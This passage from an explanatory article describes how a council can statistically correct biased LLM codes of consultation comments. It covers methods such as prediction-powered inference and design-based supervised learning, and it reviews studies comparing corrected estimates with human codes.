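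| 36% support | 2% / 1% | 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 36% support | 15% / 12% | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 2% mention migration | 0.4% / 4.9% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The last row shows the earlier example of a rare code that a model assigned too often. The model codes 95% of comments correctly, yet the basic correction makes the margin much wider. This is because human codes vary little from comment to comment when only 2% of comments deserve the code, while the model's false additions vary more. Most codes in a consultation are rare, so a council should use the weighted version by default, though the gain for a rare code may still be small.

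### Each group needs its own correction

Applying the same correction to every group does not change the estimated gap between them. If A and B are the model's estimates for two groups and c is the correction, the corrected gap is (A + c) − (B + c), which equals the original gap, A − B. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that coding more comments by hand does not reduce the bias in this gap.

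In the Station Street example, the false additions in group A and the misses in group B cancel out, so the overall correction is zero and the false gap of 20 points remains. Correcting each group separately subtracts 10 points from group A and adds 10 to group B, which brings both to the true figure of 40%.

However, each correction then relies on a smaller sample. With 5,000 comments and 200 human codes in each group, the margin of error on the corrected gap would be about 6.2 points, compared with 9.6 from the human codes alone. That is still too wide to detect a real gap of 5 points.

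Survey samplers routinely correct within groups, but *PPI is the Difference Estimator* finds this advice largely missing from the literature on prediction-powered inference. A council that buys a tool with "bias correction" should therefore ask whether it corrects each group separately. Separate corrections also help with very small groups. If staff have coded all 100 comments from one group by hand, they can fairly compare that group with the corrected figure for everyone else.

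### Regressions

A council may want to know whether tenants oppose a plan more than homeowners of the same age do, which takes a regression. **Prediction-powered inference**, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, corrects the regression's slopes as well as simple averages. For an ordinary linear regression, this amounts to three steps:

1. Run the regression on the model's codes for all the comments.
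2. In the sample, run the same regression on the differences between the human and model codes.
3. Add the two sets of slopes.

The second step is the test for group-dependent error that Ashwin and colleagues ran on the Cox's Bazar interviews. If the test shows that a model's error differs between refugees and hosts, the slope it estimates is also the correction to apply when comparing the two groups.

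**Design-based supervised learning**, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, builds the correction into the data before any regression. Every comment gets a pseudo-code. For a comment that nobody coded by hand, this is simply a prediction of the human code. For a comment in the sample, it is

prediction + (human code − prediction) ÷ π

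where π is the chance that the comment had of entering the sample. Suppose people code 400 of the 10,000 comments, so π is 0.04 and each coded comment stands for 25. If the prediction is just the model's code, a supporter whom the model missed gets 0 + 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25. Someone whom it wrongly counted gets 1 − 25, or −24. If the sample has the same 36 misses and 12 false additions as before, the pseudo-codes add up to 3,000 + 900 − 300 = 3,600, which is 36% again.

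Egami and colleagues improve the prediction by training a second program on the human codes. This program can use the model's code and other information, such as the comment's length or the group its author belongs to. They train it in rounds so that each comment's prediction comes from a program that was not trained on that comment's human code. Poor predictions make the result less precise but do not bias it in large samples, as long as the researcher knows π for every comment and π is never zero.

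In their simulation, a model's codes were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the method on 18 real datasets. In one, an older model detected misinformation with 78% accuracy, and its estimate of how common misinformation was was off by 9 points. With 100 human codes, correction removed that bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human codes alone. For toxic language, where the model was 57% accurate, correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

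### Choosing which comments people code

Human coding is more useful where the model is likely to be wrong. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the model to rate its confidence in each code. Their method, **confidence-driven inference**, selects comments for human coding in batches. A small program uses the human codes collected so far to predict the model's errors from its confidence, and comments with a higher predicted error are more likely to be selected. The final estimate divides each sampled comment's correction by its chance of selection, as in design-based supervised learning, and weights the model's codes, as in *PPI++*.

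They tested GPT-4o on five estimates about politeness, global warming headlines and political bias in news. With 500 human codes, the method was as precise as using about 650 to 2,100 human codes alone. The basic correction with a random sample did worse than human codes alone on both politeness estimates, by 17% and 8%. The basic version also lacked the weight, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of texts contributed.

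The global warming task shows the risk of judging a model by its agreement with people. GPT-4o agreed with the human coders better on this task (kappa of 0.57) than on the other subjects, but its uncorrected codes gave a result in the wrong direction. Based on those codes, headlines with words like "proven" appeared more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern, when they were less likely to.

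Choosing comments this way helps only if something predicts the model's errors. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* describes a related method that looks for differences in model error between groups of coders. If there are no such differences, the method learns only from noise and can be slightly less precise than a random sample. Some groups of speakers may also be undersampled. If a model is confidently wrong about ironic comments, and one group writes more of them, few of that group's comments will enter the sample. The estimate for that group would stay unbiased but have a wide margin of error. A council that plans to compare groups should first set a minimum sample size for each one.

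### How often do uncorrected codes mislead?

The largest test of uncorrected codes is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the model, prompt or settings a researcher happened to choose. They replicated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies using 18 models, including GPT-4o, and collected 13 million labels.

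They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human codes and another on a model's codes, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion. GPT-4o's codes showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human codes showed none. Where the human codes did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's codes showed none in 32% of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in 4%.

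Baumann and colleagues average the false-positive rate with the rate of missed and reversed differences to get a single error score. The best models scored about 31% and the smallest about 50%. Labels assigned at random would score 53%, so the smallest models were barely better than guessing.

On one task, a model's codes had an F1 of 0.96 but still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human codes showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive, so a researcher who wanted to find a difference could usually do so by trying different models and prompts.

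These rates don't translate directly to a consultation. About half of the hypotheses involved groups that a program created, for instance by keyword or text length, rather than real groups such as male and female authors. The human codes were also unusually clean, because the researchers removed texts on which coders disagreed. The models are now old, and better ones made fewer mistakes, although the gains from increasing model size were levelling off.

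#### Pooling the codes is not a correction

Replacing the model's codes with human ones where those exist, and leaving the rest alone, is not enough to correct the bias. Baumann and colleagues found that this simple pooling, like using the model's codes alone, gave false positives in 30 to 38% of cases, when a valid test should give about 5%. If the 400 human-coded comments are among the 10,000, replacing the model's codes for them adds 36 supporters and removes 12. This raises the estimate from 30% to 30.24%, when it should be 36%.

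Real corrections produced far fewer false positives. Confidence-driven inference lowered the false positive rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human codes, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But both methods missed real differences much more often than simple pooling did, by up to 60 percentage points. Pooling misses fewer partly because it treats thousands of biased codes as reliable evidence, so it reports differences too readily.

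Surprisingly, at 1,000 samples, analysis using only human codes missed the fewest real differences for any given rate of false positives. Overall, about 20% of its conclusions were wrong.

#### Is the model worth using at all?

This seems to contradict the worked example, in which the model's codes cut the margin from 4.7 points to 3.5. In theory, a weighted correction should do at least as well as human codes alone when samples are large. Several features of the test may explain why it did worse.

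One likely reason is the size of the datasets. Baumann and colleagues kept a task in the comparison unless the human codes covered more than 70% of its texts. One of their datasets has 1,599 texts, so 1,000 human codes cover 63% of it and leave little for the model to add. In the worked example, people code the equivalent of 4%. Rare codes are another likely reason. The researchers turned every task with several categories into a series of yes-or-no codes, and one task had 48 categories. As the migration example shows, a model adds little precision for a rare code and can easily reduce it. The correction software also has trouble when a sample contains very few positive cases.

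A smaller study, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025), supported correction. It compared the methods on four datasets, with codes from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning came closer to the result from a fully expert-coded dataset than a sample of expert codes alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a misinformation dataset it was worse than expert codes alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. Their regressions became unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes, which matters to a council that wants to split 400 codes among four groups.

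The two studies measured different things, since an estimate can move closer to the truth without becoming statistically significant. Together, they suggest that correction is worthwhile for common views in a large consultation with a fairly accurate model. For rare codes, or when people can code most of the comments, the human codes alone are probably enough. A council can calculate the margin of error for each method from the same sample, and should choose the method with the smaller margin regardless of which answer it prefers.

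### What the sample has to be like

Correction depends on how people chose the sample. The first 400 comments to arrive are unsuitable, because an organised campaign may send its comments in the last week. A sample balanced across categories also gives the wrong correction unless the analyst adjusts for the balancing. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing hand-coded texts this way, which is sensible for testing a model on rare codes. Suppose the council codes 200 comments that the model labelled as support and 200 that it did not. At the error rates in the example, the sample would contain about 20 false additions and 26 misses, and the basic formula would add only about 1.4 points instead of 6. Weighting each comment to account for its chance of selection restores the right answer.

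The model, its version and the prompt also have to be the same for the sample as for the rest of the comments. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the sample measures the errors of a model that coded only some of the comments. The council also cannot tune the prompt on the sample, because the correction would then be too small.

The human codes, above all, have to be right. If the coders and the model both mistake the cleaner's "lovely plan" for support, the difference between their codes is zero and the correction leaves the error in place. If only the coders make a mistake, the correction adds it to the estimate. For comments with no single right code, the corrected estimate depends on how the coders settle their disagreements.

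Careful coding of a whole sample is expensive, so Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, make two corrections. Ordinary coders code the full sample, and an expert decides the codes for a random part of it. The expert can review more of the comments on which the coders disagreed, as long as those on which they agreed also have a known chance of selection. The expert's codes correct the ordinary coders' codes, which then correct the model's. In tests on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, when the ordinary codes carried useful information, the typical error was 10 to 17% lower than with the expert's codes alone. The expert's own biases remain, because the method treats the expert's decisions as correct.

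### What correction leaves unrepaired

A corrected total doesn't show which comments the model got wrong. At the example's error rates, the model misreads about 1,200 of the 10,000 comments. Coding 400 comments by hand would catch about 48 of these errors, leaving roughly 1,150 people on the wrong side in the council's files. The pseudo-codes don't help, since a code of 25 or −24 doesn't describe one person's opinion. Egami and colleagues accept that their method is not for research that needs each document classified. If the council sends supporters' comments to one officer and opponents' to another, the cleaner's comment still goes to the wrong officer.

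Correction does equally little for a written summary. It can replace "30% supported the plan" with "36%", but it can't restore an argument that the model left out or tone down a sentence that makes opponents sound unreasonable. It also can't help with a view that has no code, because there is no total to correct.
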